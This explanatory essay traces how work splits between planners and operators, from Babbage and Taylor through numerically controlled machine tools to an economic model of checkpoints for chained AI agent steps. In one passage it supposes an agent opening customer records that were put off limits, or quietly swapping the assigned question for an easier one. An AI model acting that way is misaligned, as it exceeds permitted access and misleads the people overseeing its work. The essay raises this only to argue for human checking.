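# Humans plan, machines execute: research on the division of labour between planners and operators

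## What does it mean to split planning from operating?

In a division of labour between planners and operators, one party decides what should happen and another carries it out. In the version known as "humans plan, machines execute", people set the goals, choose the plan and judge the results, and machines work through the steps. Writers on manufacturing described a similar arrangement in the 1830s. Psychologists and engineers took it up after the Second World War, as aircraft and industrial plants began to run automatically for long stretches, and economists have returned to it now that AI systems do office work. Each group has its own vocabulary, and some of their terms conflict.

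### Terms and a running example

Planning means setting the goal, breaking it into steps and setting the limits the operator must work within. Operating means carrying out the steps. Checking means comparing the output with what the planner wanted and deciding whether the work continues. A checkpoint is a point at which a person does this. A planner delegates a task by handing it over with some discretion over how to do it.

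On a shop floor, the "operator" runs the lathe, but in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, the operator is often the person who watches while the system runs itself. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which "operators" have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Below, "operator" means the human or machine that carries out the steps, and "supervisor" means the person who watches a machine and can intervene.

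*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present the findings. Suppose the employer is a retailer whose customers have stopped coming back. The data scientist and a machine could share the work in at least three ways.

| Step | Check every step | Check once | Hand over the goal |
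|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Person | Person | Machine |
| 2. Fetch the data | Machine; person checks | Machine | Machine |
| 3. Build the analysis | Machine; person checks | Machine | Machine |
| 4. Draft the report | Machine; person checks | Machine; person checks | Machine; person checks |
| 5. Present the findings | Person | Person | Person |

When a person checks every step, an error in the data gets no further than the next check. The middle column shows Demirer and colleagues' own example, in which steps 2 to 4 form what they call an AI chain, a run of adjacent steps where a person checks only the last output. In the right-hand column, the data scientist says only that customers are not returning, and the machine plans as well as operates because it decides which question about them to answer.

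Even in the middle column, the machine does some of the planning. Nobody told it which sales records to use, or whether to leave out people who bought once during a clearance. Any plan leaves smaller plans to whoever carries it out, so the split is a matter of how much detail the planner decides.

Checking takes time too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025) found that people who gave whole tasks to AI tools were 17.7% slower than people who worked without AI. Their work shifted from building things to reviewing and debugging the AI's drafts. People who used AI for help within their own way of working were 24.3% faster. Better agents should need less correcting than the 2025 tools did, but somebody will still have to read their reports.

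Whoever checks the work also needs some authority over it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes the party who performs an activity from the party who may approve, redirect or stop it. An AI "critic" may find the flaw in an analysis but have no power to halt the work. A person's approval is meaningful only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further tests and refuse.

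### Origins in the workshop

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, gave an economic reason for dividing work that still explains much of how work is divided. Adam Smith had credited the division of labour with greater dexterity, less time lost between jobs and the invention of machines. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage added that a manufacturer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill that each process needs. A worker who made the whole article would need enough skill for its hardest part, and would earn the same wage while doing the easiest.

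He worked this through for pins. Ten people, working one after another, needed a little over seven and a half hours to make a pound of pins, at a labour cost of about 13 pence. Their daily wages ran from 4½ pence for a boy to 6 shillings for the man who whitened the pins. Had that man done every process at his own rate of pay, and no more slowly than the others, the labour would have cost about 46 pence. (Babbage puts this at three and three quarter times the cost of divided labour; his own figures come to nearer 3.6.)

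Babbage held that the same rule applied to mental work, and his example already had a planner, an operator and a checker. After the Revolution, the French government wanted an enormous set of mathematical tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who directed the project, divided his staff into three sections. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas best suited to simple calculation by many people. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into starting numbers, gave these out, and checked the results without repeating the work. Sixty to eighty others did the calculating, using only addition and subtraction.

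Nine in ten of Prony's calculators knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. A table of squares shows how so little arithmetic could be enough. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2, so anyone who has the first few numbers and can add can extend the table indefinitely. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace this whole third section of workers one day, after which the mathematicians would look for new methods to suit the machine. A machine could take over the steps because the planners had divided the work so finely that no step required judgement.

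Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, also separated planning from operating in the machine shop. A machinist of his day worked from a drawing and chose the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed of the lathe himself. In 1880 Taylor began twenty-six years of experiments on metal cutting. He reduced the results, which involved twelve variables, to a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it. Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, assigned such work to a planning department, whose functions included analysing every order and timing all hand work. He expected owners to object to the expense, and answered that the shop already did nearly all of this planning, mostly at the wages of high-priced mechanics. This is Babbage's argument about pin-making applied to mental work. In *The Principles of Scientific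 Management*, Taylor counted the planning room among the mechanisms of his system and complained that hundreds of people had mistaken the mechanism for the essence.

The American Marxist Harry Braverman saw the split as essentially a matter of control. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he drew three principles from Taylor's writings: management gathers workers' knowledge, keeps it in the planning office, and uses that monopoly to direct each step of the work. He called the second the separation of conception from execution. He preferred that phrase to "mental and manual labour" because managers go on to divide mental work in the same way.

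Taylor told a committee of the House of Representatives that a workman could not develop a science of his own job because he had neither the time nor the money for experiments. Braverman thought this showed only who could afford the study. He could also quote Taylor's admission that the system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines. Taylor claimed that workers would also benefit, as labourers moved up to machinists' work and machinists to foremen's. Braverman granted that some did in growing industries, but thought that their rise hid a long decline in skill for everyone else. Taylor's texts cannot settle that dispute, which is about what happened to skills over generations. They do support Braverman's narrower point that Taylor meant the separation to make the operator cheaper and easier to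 replace.

### How human factors describes the same division

Unlike managers, who had focused on cost, researchers in human factors asked who could do a step best. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a comparison of people and machines, still called the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, computing, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each function to whichever was better at it.

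The list becomes outdated as machines improve. Perceiving patterns and improvising can no longer safely be listed as human strengths. Comparing single functions also leaves out how they connect. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a firm can save money by giving AI a step that a person does better, if AI already does the steps next to it. Researchers who came after the list let the division change during the work, for instance when the person has too much to do. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) describe the origins of this "adaptive automation" in *Human automation interaction research*.

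The Fitts list gives each function wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, allowed for shades in between. Their subject was the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and they set out ten levels of automation:

- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then recommends one, then selects one that the person may or may not carry out.
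- At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person time to stop it, and otherwise acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards: always, on request, or when it judges that the person should know.
- At level 10 it decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell anyone.

When the data scientist's report is ready for the retailer's directors, a level 5 machine asks before sending it, while a level 6 machine announces that it will send it at noon. If a busy supervisor doesn't answer, the report is held at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

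Sheridan and Verplank advised adding modest computer aids and keeping people for the higher-level planning and decisions, rather than aiming for level 10 in their own time, partly because nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous undersea robot. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected. A single scale is limited because every move up it takes control away from the person, and because a system may be highly automatic in one part of its work and hardly at all in another.

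In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

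Most of the data scientist's job fits the four stages. Fetching the data is acquisition and building the analysis is analysis. Drafting the report belongs largely to the third stage, because the draft settles which explanation to put forward and what to recommend. Presenting the findings carries out that choice, which is the fourth stage. Defining the question doesn't fit any stage. The stages suit a pilot or a plant controller, who is given a goal before the shift starts, so they describe how to divide the work of pursuing a goal but not who sets it. They also recur on a smaller scale inside each step. For example, to fetch the data, someone has to find out which records exist, judge them, choose some and run the query. It takes experiments to show which combinations of stage and level a person can supervise well, and most of the evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms.

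### AI agents and the conditions of a stable split

Prony's calculators and Taylor's machinists received their steps from somebody else. An AI agent, a system that takes a goal and carries out many steps with software tools, chooses at least some of the steps itself. How much a person can hand over at once depends on how long a task the agent can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, probably enough for steps 2 to 4 of many small analyses. But the agent may fail half of the time on tasks of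 that length, so somebody has to check which attempts failed.

A stable split is one in which people go on directing as the machines improve. It rests on three conditions.

Under Babbage's rule, a firm should buy no more skill than each process needs, and this applies to planners too. The retailer will keep a data scientist to define questions and check reports for as long as that work is worth more than it costs. If a machine comes to define the questions about as well, the same rule that once separated the planner from the operator implies that the firm should do without the planner.

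People also have to be able to direct the machines. The data scientist knows what to ask, and when to distrust a chart, partly because she has fetched and cleaned a lot of data herself. Braverman worried that workers would lose the knowledge that goes into the plan, but when machines are the operators, the planner may lose it instead.

The machines also have to follow their instructions. This was hardly a concern with a human calculator who could only add and subtract, but an agent that picks its own steps might open customer records that the retailer had put off limits, or replace the question with one that is easier to answer from the data. Checkpoints guard against this, but each one makes directing more expensive. Removing them saves money but leaves the data scientist with less practice at judging the work, so an arrangement that does well on the first condition can weaken the other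 two.

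## Did earlier automation keep planners and operators apart?

Firms have handed long sequences of steps to programmable machines before, and machine tools are a good case for studying who did the planning afterwards. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Even where a planning department like Taylor's chose the settings, a machinist moved the cutter with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and hand. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to put those movements on tape, one that left much of the planning with the machinist and one that moved it to an office.

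### Two ways to program a machine tool

A car factory needs enough copies of a part to justify buying a machine that makes nothing else. Most machine tools make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one needs instructions that its owner can change between batches. The historian David Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) describes two solutions. In one of them, record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions. The tape then made the machine repeat those motions for every later part.

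Numerical control began with the drawing instead. John Parsons, an Air Force subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path along as many as five axes, and broke the path down into hundreds or thousands of instructions, called the part program, which went onto punched tape in code. The programmer had to settle the order of the cuts, the speed of the cutter and the feed (how fast the tool and the metal move past each other) before cutting began. Machinists had previously made many of these decisions while making the part.

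Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a longer history first published in 1984, compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards somebody had to work out on graph paper from a drawn pattern. Record-playback was more like the later player pianos, which reproduced the playing of a particular pianist. GE's engineers promoted it as a way to reproduce the work of a few outstanding machinists, so that a firm could hire lower-paid people to run the tapes. Its designers were not trying to save the machinist's job. But the firm would still have needed people on the floor who could plan a job, because every new part and every change of design needed a new recording.

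Erik Christenson, a consultant with Britain's Trades Union Congress, found some support for this in 1968. In the British plants he studied, machinists kept their old pay scale and control of the process only where they programmed by record-playback or another manual method. But he found only six record-playback machines.

### Why firms chose numerical control

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control because it gave them control of the shop. GE began its record-playback project in 1946, after a strike that year had closed all its plants. The engineers built the system in Schenectady, New York, where machinists led the union, and did not tell the union about it. Some visitors to the demonstrations objected that the machine could only repeat what a machinist had done, when they wanted it to follow their own instructions. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE,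 recalled that record-playback left control of speeds, feeds and output with the machinist and that numerical control shifted it to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

Noble also reports other reasons. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts that needed cutting along four or five axes at once. No machinist could make these cuts by hand, so they could not be recorded on tape. The motors that moved the machine introduced small errors, which affected record-playback twice, during recording and again during playback. The engineers also had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronism. GE never finished the system. It also dealt only with machine tool builders, so many factories that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it.

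Noble replies that a machinist could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking, so the Air Force's need for wing sections was no reason for everyone else to give up on recording. Numerical control was not obviously cheaper, either. Early studies of its economics focused on the cutting time it saved, although the programming was expensive, and Noble writes that numerous firms went bankrupt after believing the salesmen.

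The Air Force's money explains much of the rest. Between 1949 and 1959 the US military spent at least $62 million on developing numerical control and spreading it through industry. In 1955 the Air Force changed its orders for stockpiled machine tools from tracer control, in which the cutter follows a template, to numerical control, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was in the MIT laboratory. It then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. It also pushed the industry to adopt a standard programming language, APT, which could direct five-axis cutting and therefore needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers, which small shops could seldom afford. Thomas Edwards, whom the Air Force had assigned to monitor the MIT project, urged his superiors to develop recorded motion as a cheaper method for machine tools,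 but they had already invested too much in numerical control.

An aircraft company that bought numerical control in the late 1950s may have wanted power over its machinists, a military contract, or both. The recollections of GE's staff cannot separate these motives, but they do show that control appealed to managers and that some said so openly. Noble also establishes that record-playback was a workable alternative and that American firms dropped it before giving it a fair trial in ordinary production. He makes the stronger claim that managers rejected it mainly because it relied on machinists, but he mentions an exception himself. Record-playback was for many years the dominant method in industrial robots, so managers evidently accepted recorded skill in some places.

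### What happened on the shop floor

Once the machines arrived, many managers tried to keep planning in the office. Earl Lundgren, a sociologist who studied seven Midwestern shops in the late 1960s, reported that management in every shop intended to move as much planning as possible into the office. At a plant in Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why the operators didn't write their own programs, since much of the programming was simple. They answered that operators would not know how to set feeds and speeds or understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that the same operators already adjusted the settings on ordinary machines and read the tapes to catch mistakes. One manager eventually admitted that they did not want operators to program.

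But the office could not plan everything. Cutters wear down, castings vary, and metal that is flat in the clamp may curve when released. The programs also contained errors. Someone had to stand at the machine and correct for all this, and a mistake could wreck very expensive equipment. Firms that had put unskilled people on the new machines soon upgraded the job. In his 1979 essay, Noble concluded that operators had, on the whole, not been deskilled as managers expected.

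Operators used the same corrections to regain some control over the pace of work. The machines had a dial that let the operator run a job faster or slower than the program specified, and in some shops all the dials were set to 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers wrote programs at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that an operator who turned the dial down to 77 per cent ran the job at about the rate they wanted. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble producing good parts. Operators needed discretion to make parts properly, and managers could not give it to them without also letting them slow the work.

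By the late 1970s, computer numerical control had put a small computer on the machine, so people could edit programs there. Noble compared how a GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, dealt with this. The two factories had roughly the same number of employees, made similar products (aircraft parts and turbines) and used the same types of machine.

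At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and management often locked the controls. If a program failed on a night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, the operators took over part of the planning. They learned programming and routinely edited the programs, adding and removing operations, changing the sequence and sometimes altering the whole structure. When an operator was satisfied, a programmer approved the corrected tape and put it in the library.

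Noble credits the difference largely to the Norwegian metalworkers' union, which had hired a government computing centre to study the new systems and had won a right to take part in decisions about them. He calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. Two plants, chosen by an author with a strong view, are not enough to establish how common either arrangement was, but they are enough to refute the idea that the machine determines who plans.

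James Fallows, who reviewed *Forces of Production*, admired the history but thought Noble overstated how far automation oppresses and deskills workers. In an exchange with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, agreed that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting. But he wrote that those companies had fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He said the machines had most of their effect in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where he saw workers rise "from bee to architect". Kuttner ran such a business and had reason to think well of it, but his point about Noble's sample is fair. Large military contractors had the most bureaucracy and the least need to watch costs, so Noble studied the firms where a separate programming office was most likely.

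In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, the sociologist Maryellen Kelley (1990) asked how workplaces that let blue-collar workers take on programming differ from those that do not. She assumed that programmable machines are compatible with both arrangements, as Lynn and Kongsberg illustrate, and looked to the workplace to explain this variation.

Economists later found that computerised equipment could raise the demand for skill. In *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) compared plants within one narrow industry, valve manufacturing. Plants that bought new computer-enhanced equipment also began to make more customised valves and adopted new human resource practices. According to Bartel and colleagues, the equipment shortened setup times, which helped the plants customise, and increased the skills that workers needed.

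Customised orders probably account for some of the extra skill. Operators face new problems when a plant changes valves every day, whereas a plant that makes the same valve for a month can correct its program once and leave it alone. But operators at Lynn had no right to change a faulty program, even if they had the skill to recognise one.

The gains also went to those who kept their jobs. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that, from 1970 to 2010, industries more exposed to computer-controlled tools raised labour productivity and cut production employment. Union members were largely protected from the job losses, and some workers went back to school to retrain. So a plant could ask more of each operator while its industry employed fewer of them, which is one reason Taylor and Braverman could disagree about what the same kind of change did for workers.

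### Cheaper answers and cheaper questions

The machine-tool cases don't explain why computers sometimes strengthen the office and sometimes the shop floor. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the outcome depends on what the computers make easier.

The theory predicts that decisions move down the hierarchy when technology makes information easier to get, and up when it makes communication easier. Suppose a plant manager has to decide whether to accept a rush order. If she can easily look up what is in stock, which machines are free and what overtime would cost, she can decide herself without becoming an expert on every department. But if a question to headquarters takes a minute instead of a day, the firm can rely on a few experts there and needs less knowledge in the plant.

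Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in America and Europe. Their measure of information technology for plant managers was enterprise resource planning, software that combines a firm's records of orders, stock and costs. For production workers, it was computer-aided design and manufacturing, which helps people design a part and turn the design into machine instructions. They reported in their 2009 working paper that both technologies were associated with more autonomy for their users and wider spans of control (more subordinates per manager). Data networks, their measure of communication technology, were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers.

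The correlation could also arise because a firm that already decides everything at headquarters has more use for a data network. To address this, the economists used differences in telecommunication costs between countries that arose from regulation, and the results held up. These differences give a better test of the effect of cheap communication because a national regulator does not set telephone charges to suit the way one manufacturer organises its plants.

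Computer-aided manufacturing goes with more autonomy for production workers, which is striking because it belongs to the same family as numerical control. The computer's location may explain part of this. In the 1970s some engineers promoted direct numerical control, in which a single computer ran all the machine tools in a plant. In the terms of Bloom and colleagues, such a system mainly makes it easier to send the office's plan to the floor. A computer on each machine makes it easier for the operator to get information about the job and to change the plan herself.

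However, Lynn's machines had computers, and managers locked them. Readily available information makes it easier to let workers decide, but managers may still refuse. Workers' autonomy was also limited in all these studies. The operators at Kongsberg could rewrite an entire program, but they did not choose what the factory made.

### Drivers and dispatchers

Trucking offers a second test, in which the operator works all day out of the planner's sight. American trucking firms began to install on-board computers in the late 1980s. The simpler ones recorded how the driver drove, including the truck's speed and how long the engine idled, so the firm could check after the trip whether the driver had operated the truck well. More advanced ones also reported where the truck was and carried messages between driver and dispatcher, so the dispatcher could change the plan during the journey, for example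 by sending a half-empty truck to collect another load.

In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard studied how the spread of these computers between 1987 and 1997 affected whether shippers used their own trucks or hired carriers. Features that improved drivers' incentives led shippers to use their own trucks for more hauls, while features that helped firms allocate trucks and loads led them to hire carriers more often.

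The design of the driver's job is part of the explanation. A shipper's own driver may also sort the goods, carry them in and deal with the customer. The more duties he has, the harder it is for the firm to tell whether he looked after the truck, and a recorder helps the firm check this. A for-hire carrier serves many shippers, so it gains more from knowing where every truck is and which load is nearest.

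The computers also changed who owned the trucks. An owner-operator drives his own vehicle and bears the cost of treating it badly, so a carrier has less need to watch him. Fuel economy was better in trucks with on-board computers, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-operators, as one would expect if owner-operators already drove carefully. As carriers found it easier to hold drivers to a standard, they subcontracted fewer hauls to owner-operators and gave more to employees in company trucks.

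Nobody had automated the driving. A firm that could not observe its drivers had relied on ownership to make them careful, and ownership also gave them some independence. Once the firm could read a record of each trip, it no longer needed drivers to be owners. This suggests that how much an operator may decide depends partly on what the planner can see, whether or not a machine takes over any steps. The dispatchers in these studies were still people, whereas software now assigns work to some drivers.

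### Robots and the number of managers

*The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) linked firms' investment in robots to higher total employment and fewer managers, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if automation simply replaced operators and left planners in place. The study used five years of data on Canadian businesses, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Robots Are Coming*. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) also reports that the managers who remained had wider spans of control. In an invented example, a firm that went from 100 workers and 10 managers to 108 workers and 9 managers would raise its average span from 10 workers per manager to 12.

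The robots may not have caused the rise in employment, since a firm with a full order book may buy robots and hire people in the same year. Growth is less likely to explain the fall in managers, because a growing firm would normally need more of them. The researchers suggest that managers had spent part of their time supervising people whose work the robots changed or took over. They also found that firms employed fewer middle-skilled workers and more low-skilled and high-skilled ones, which may also have changed how much management the workforce needed.

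The number of managers can fall without firms planning less. The engineers who program a robot decide the order and speed of its movements, but a firm may not count any of them as managers. The decline in managers may instead reflect less supervision of operators, a task that Taylor's planning department had expanded.

The technology ruled out some arrangements but did not determine who planned. Machinists could not have recorded a five-axis cut, and programmers could not foresee every bad casting. Firms divided the work within those limits, under pressure from customers, unions and costs, and some of their choices were expensive. GE's managers at Lynn could keep operators out of the programs only if they accepted that machines would stand idle through the night.

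## When does it pay to let a machine run several steps without a check?

An AI agent that makes a mistake may still finish its task and deliver a tidy report based on the wrong records, so the problem is harder to notice than an idle machine. Somebody has to check the agent's work, and the firm has to decide how many steps it should take before each check.

### What a chain costs

Demirer and colleagues built an economic model of this choice. A firm makes its product through a fixed sequence of steps, and it can handle each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it before anything else happens. In an automated step, AI does the work and the result goes straight into another AI step. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one.

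The firm wants to use as little human time as possible. If the person rejects an attempt, the AI tries again, and this continues until an attempt succeeds. An AI that succeeds half of the time needs two attempts on average, and the person has to instruct it and check it both times. The expected human time for a chain of n steps is therefore

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time it takes to give the instructions and check the last step once, and each q is the probability that the AI gets that step right. A longer chain doesn't raise t, because the person still checks one output. It does make success less likely, because every step has to go right in the same attempt.

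One of the paper's examples has two kinds of step. An easy step takes a person 8 units of time by hand. The AI gets it right 70 per cent of the time, and a check takes 6 units. A single easy step isn't worth giving to the AI, because getting a correct result takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 units, on average. But two easy steps in a row can be chained and checked once at the end, which takes an average of 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or about 12.2 units, against 16 by hand. A hard step takes 6 units by hand, and the AI gets it right only 30 per cent of the time, so a person does it. A job with two steps of each kind takes 28 units if they alternate, because no chain is worth forming, and about 24.2 if the easy steps are adjacent.

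Suppose a longer job has ten steps that take 5 units each by hand, or 50 in all. The AI always fails at five of them and always succeeds at the other five, where a check takes 1 unit. If the two kinds alternate, a person does the five hard steps and makes five checks, which takes 30 units. If the five easy steps are adjacent, one check covers them all and the total falls to 26. Most of the saving comes from using AI at all, because a check takes only 1 unit. If a check took 4 units, the job would take 45 units with the steps alternating, but only 29 with the easy steps adjacent.

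In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports a comparison between lecturing and tutoring. Teachers who lecture prepare their material in advance, so AI can do several parts of the preparation in succession. Tutors do many of the same tasks, but while interacting continuously with a student, which would keep interrupting a series of AI steps.

Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index to compare whole jobs. The index rises as the steps that AI does well become more scattered. They prove that, if all checks take the same time, the index lies between one eighth and five quarters of the lowest cost the firm could achieve. Those bounds are wide, so the index can rank jobs only roughly.

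### Why AI may get a step that a person does better

In most economic models of automation, a firm gives each task to the person or machine that does it more cheaply. A three-step example shows how this rule can fail when tasks form a chain.

| Step | By hand | One check | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
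| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the steps are assigned one at a time, the first two should go to a person and the last to the AI, for a total cost of 35.4. Chaining all three costs 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6.

The firm gains by giving the AI the middle step, even though the AI fails at it seven times in ten, because this avoids a separate check on the first step. The AI almost always gets the first step right, but checking it takes 25 units, and the firm can skip that check only if the output goes straight into another AI step. A single check at the end, which takes 4 units, then covers the whole chain. Without the first step, the firm would leave the middle one to a person, because a chain of the last two steps would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for doing the middle step by hand and giving only the last to the AI.

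Burnham's article, published by the business school of several of the paper's authors, presents such chains as worthwhile even if the quality of individual steps is slightly lower. In the model, quality does not fall, because the person rejects about three attempts in four and accepts only a chain in which every step is right. The AI's weakness instead makes the firm's work take longer. This works only if the person can tell a good chain from a bad one.

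### How far apart should the checkpoints be?

The cost formula also gives the best distance between checkpoints in a long job where all the steps are alike. Let each step succeed with probability q. A chain of n steps then costs t ÷ qⁿ, or t ÷ (n × qⁿ) for each step. The cost is lowest when n × qⁿ is highest, which is also when its logarithm, ln n + n ln q, is highest. Setting the derivative, 1/n + ln q, to zero gives

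n = −1 ÷ ln q

| Success rate per step | Best number of steps per check | Chance that the whole run succeeds | Checks needed per step | Checks needed per step with no chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 34% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.29 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.03 | 1.01 |

If a machine fails at one step in a hundred instead of one in ten, the firm can put its checkpoints ten times as far apart. Chaining steps together saves about a third of the checking at a success rate of 0.7 and almost all of it at 0.99.

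However good the AI becomes, a run of the best length succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (one divided by e, the base of natural logarithms). As the AI improved, the supervisor would see fewer and longer runs, but she would still reject nearly two out of three finished runs. That may be tolerable when a failed run wastes only a check. Demirer and colleagues assume that each extra attempt by the AI is free, which is roughly true for a firm that pays a flat subscription. If the firm pays for every step the AI takes, long failed runs become expensive and the best length is shorter.

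A firm can also check more often than the formula recommends without using much more human time, which is useful if it has another reason to want more checks, such as a supervisor who sometimes misses things. At a success rate of 0.9 per step, checking every five steps takes about 18 per cent more human time than checking every ten, and 59 per cent of the runs succeed instead of 35.

### Hand-offs and the boundaries of jobs

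So far, one person has done all the human work at a fixed wage, but given more time, a firm can also change who does what. For this case, Demirer and colleagues calculate the cost of a job as its wage multiplied by the time it takes. They assume that the wage reflects every skill the job requires, so a professor earns a professor's pay even while wiping the board.

Handing work from one worker to the next takes time, because the first has to explain what has happened so far. If it took none, the firm would give each task to a separate specialist, as Babbage's rule suggests. The hand-off is quick at a natural break, such as a signed-off specification, and slow partway through a piece of work. For example, the university could find somebody cheaper than the lecturer to wipe the board, but the lecture would have to wait.

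Hand-offs were expensive in earlier automation too. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) uses data from factories that make optoelectronic semiconductors for data communications. For many steps, loading and unloading the machine made up more than 10 per cent of the production cost, and dividing the work costs at least that much. In the paper's theory, adding tasks to a step raises a machine's cost faster than a person's, so firms automate the longest steps last. AI can perform several different steps in succession, and much of the saving from such a chain comes from avoiding the transfers between steps.

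AI changes both the skill a job needs and the time it takes to hand work over, as another of the paper's examples illustrates. Task 1 needs 3 units of skill and takes 1 unit of time, task 2 needs 1 and takes 2, and task 3 needs 2 and takes 2. A hand-off after task 1 takes 3 units of time, and one after task 2 takes half a unit. A separate specialist for each task would cost 18.5 in total, and one worker who did everything would cost 30. The cheapest design, at 18, gives tasks 1 and 2 to one worker and task 3 to another.

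Suppose AI takes over task 1, and the person who checks it needs only 1 unit of skill. Three separate jobs then cost 10.5, compared with 11 for the old design, so the firm should split the first job. If AI instead cuts the skill and time for task 3 to a tenth, a single job with all three tasks becomes cheapest, at about 13.4 compared with 14.0 for the old design. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

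A planner such as a data scientist might therefore end up with a broad job that runs from the question to the presentation, or her employer might give the checking to someone who is paid less. The model allows the second outcome because a chain requires only the skill to check its last step, not the skill to do the automated steps inside it.

### Sudden reorganisation

As AI improves, the division of work changes in jumps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with an easy step, at which the AI succeeds with probability α, and a hard one, with probability α¹¹. The easy step takes 8 units of time by hand and the hard one takes 6. The firm does both steps by hand when α is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives the AI the easy step and checks the result. Above that, it gives the AI both steps and checks once at the end.

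Raising reliability from 0.87 to 0.92 saves only about a quarter of a unit. Raising it from 0.92 to 0.97 saves about 4.6 units, because the person no longer does the hard step and every further gain in reliability applies to both steps. The division of work changes abruptly at the threshold, although costs don't. A firm might therefore keep people on a step through years of improvement in AI and then take them off it after one more small gain.

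Demirer and colleagues compare this with the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings modest gains until firms have reorganised around it. Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, told Burnham that before the threshold "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains". The firm in the model avoids that loss because it can keep working by hand until AI is worth using. Real firms often have to pay for software and training before they know whether they will benefit, and the model does not include those costs.

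### Do firms use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in 872 American occupations. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US government database, and used records from Anthropic to see which tasks people did with its chatbot, Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the economists asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in a reasonable order. The figures that follow predate the paper's October 2026 revision.

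The economists first asked whether the tasks that people do with AI sit next to one another. The average run of such tasks was 1.45 tasks long, which was longer than when they shuffled the order of tasks 1,000 times, so AI use does cluster. But an average of 1.45 means that at least 55 per cent of the runs contained only one task, and a run of one task saves no checks.

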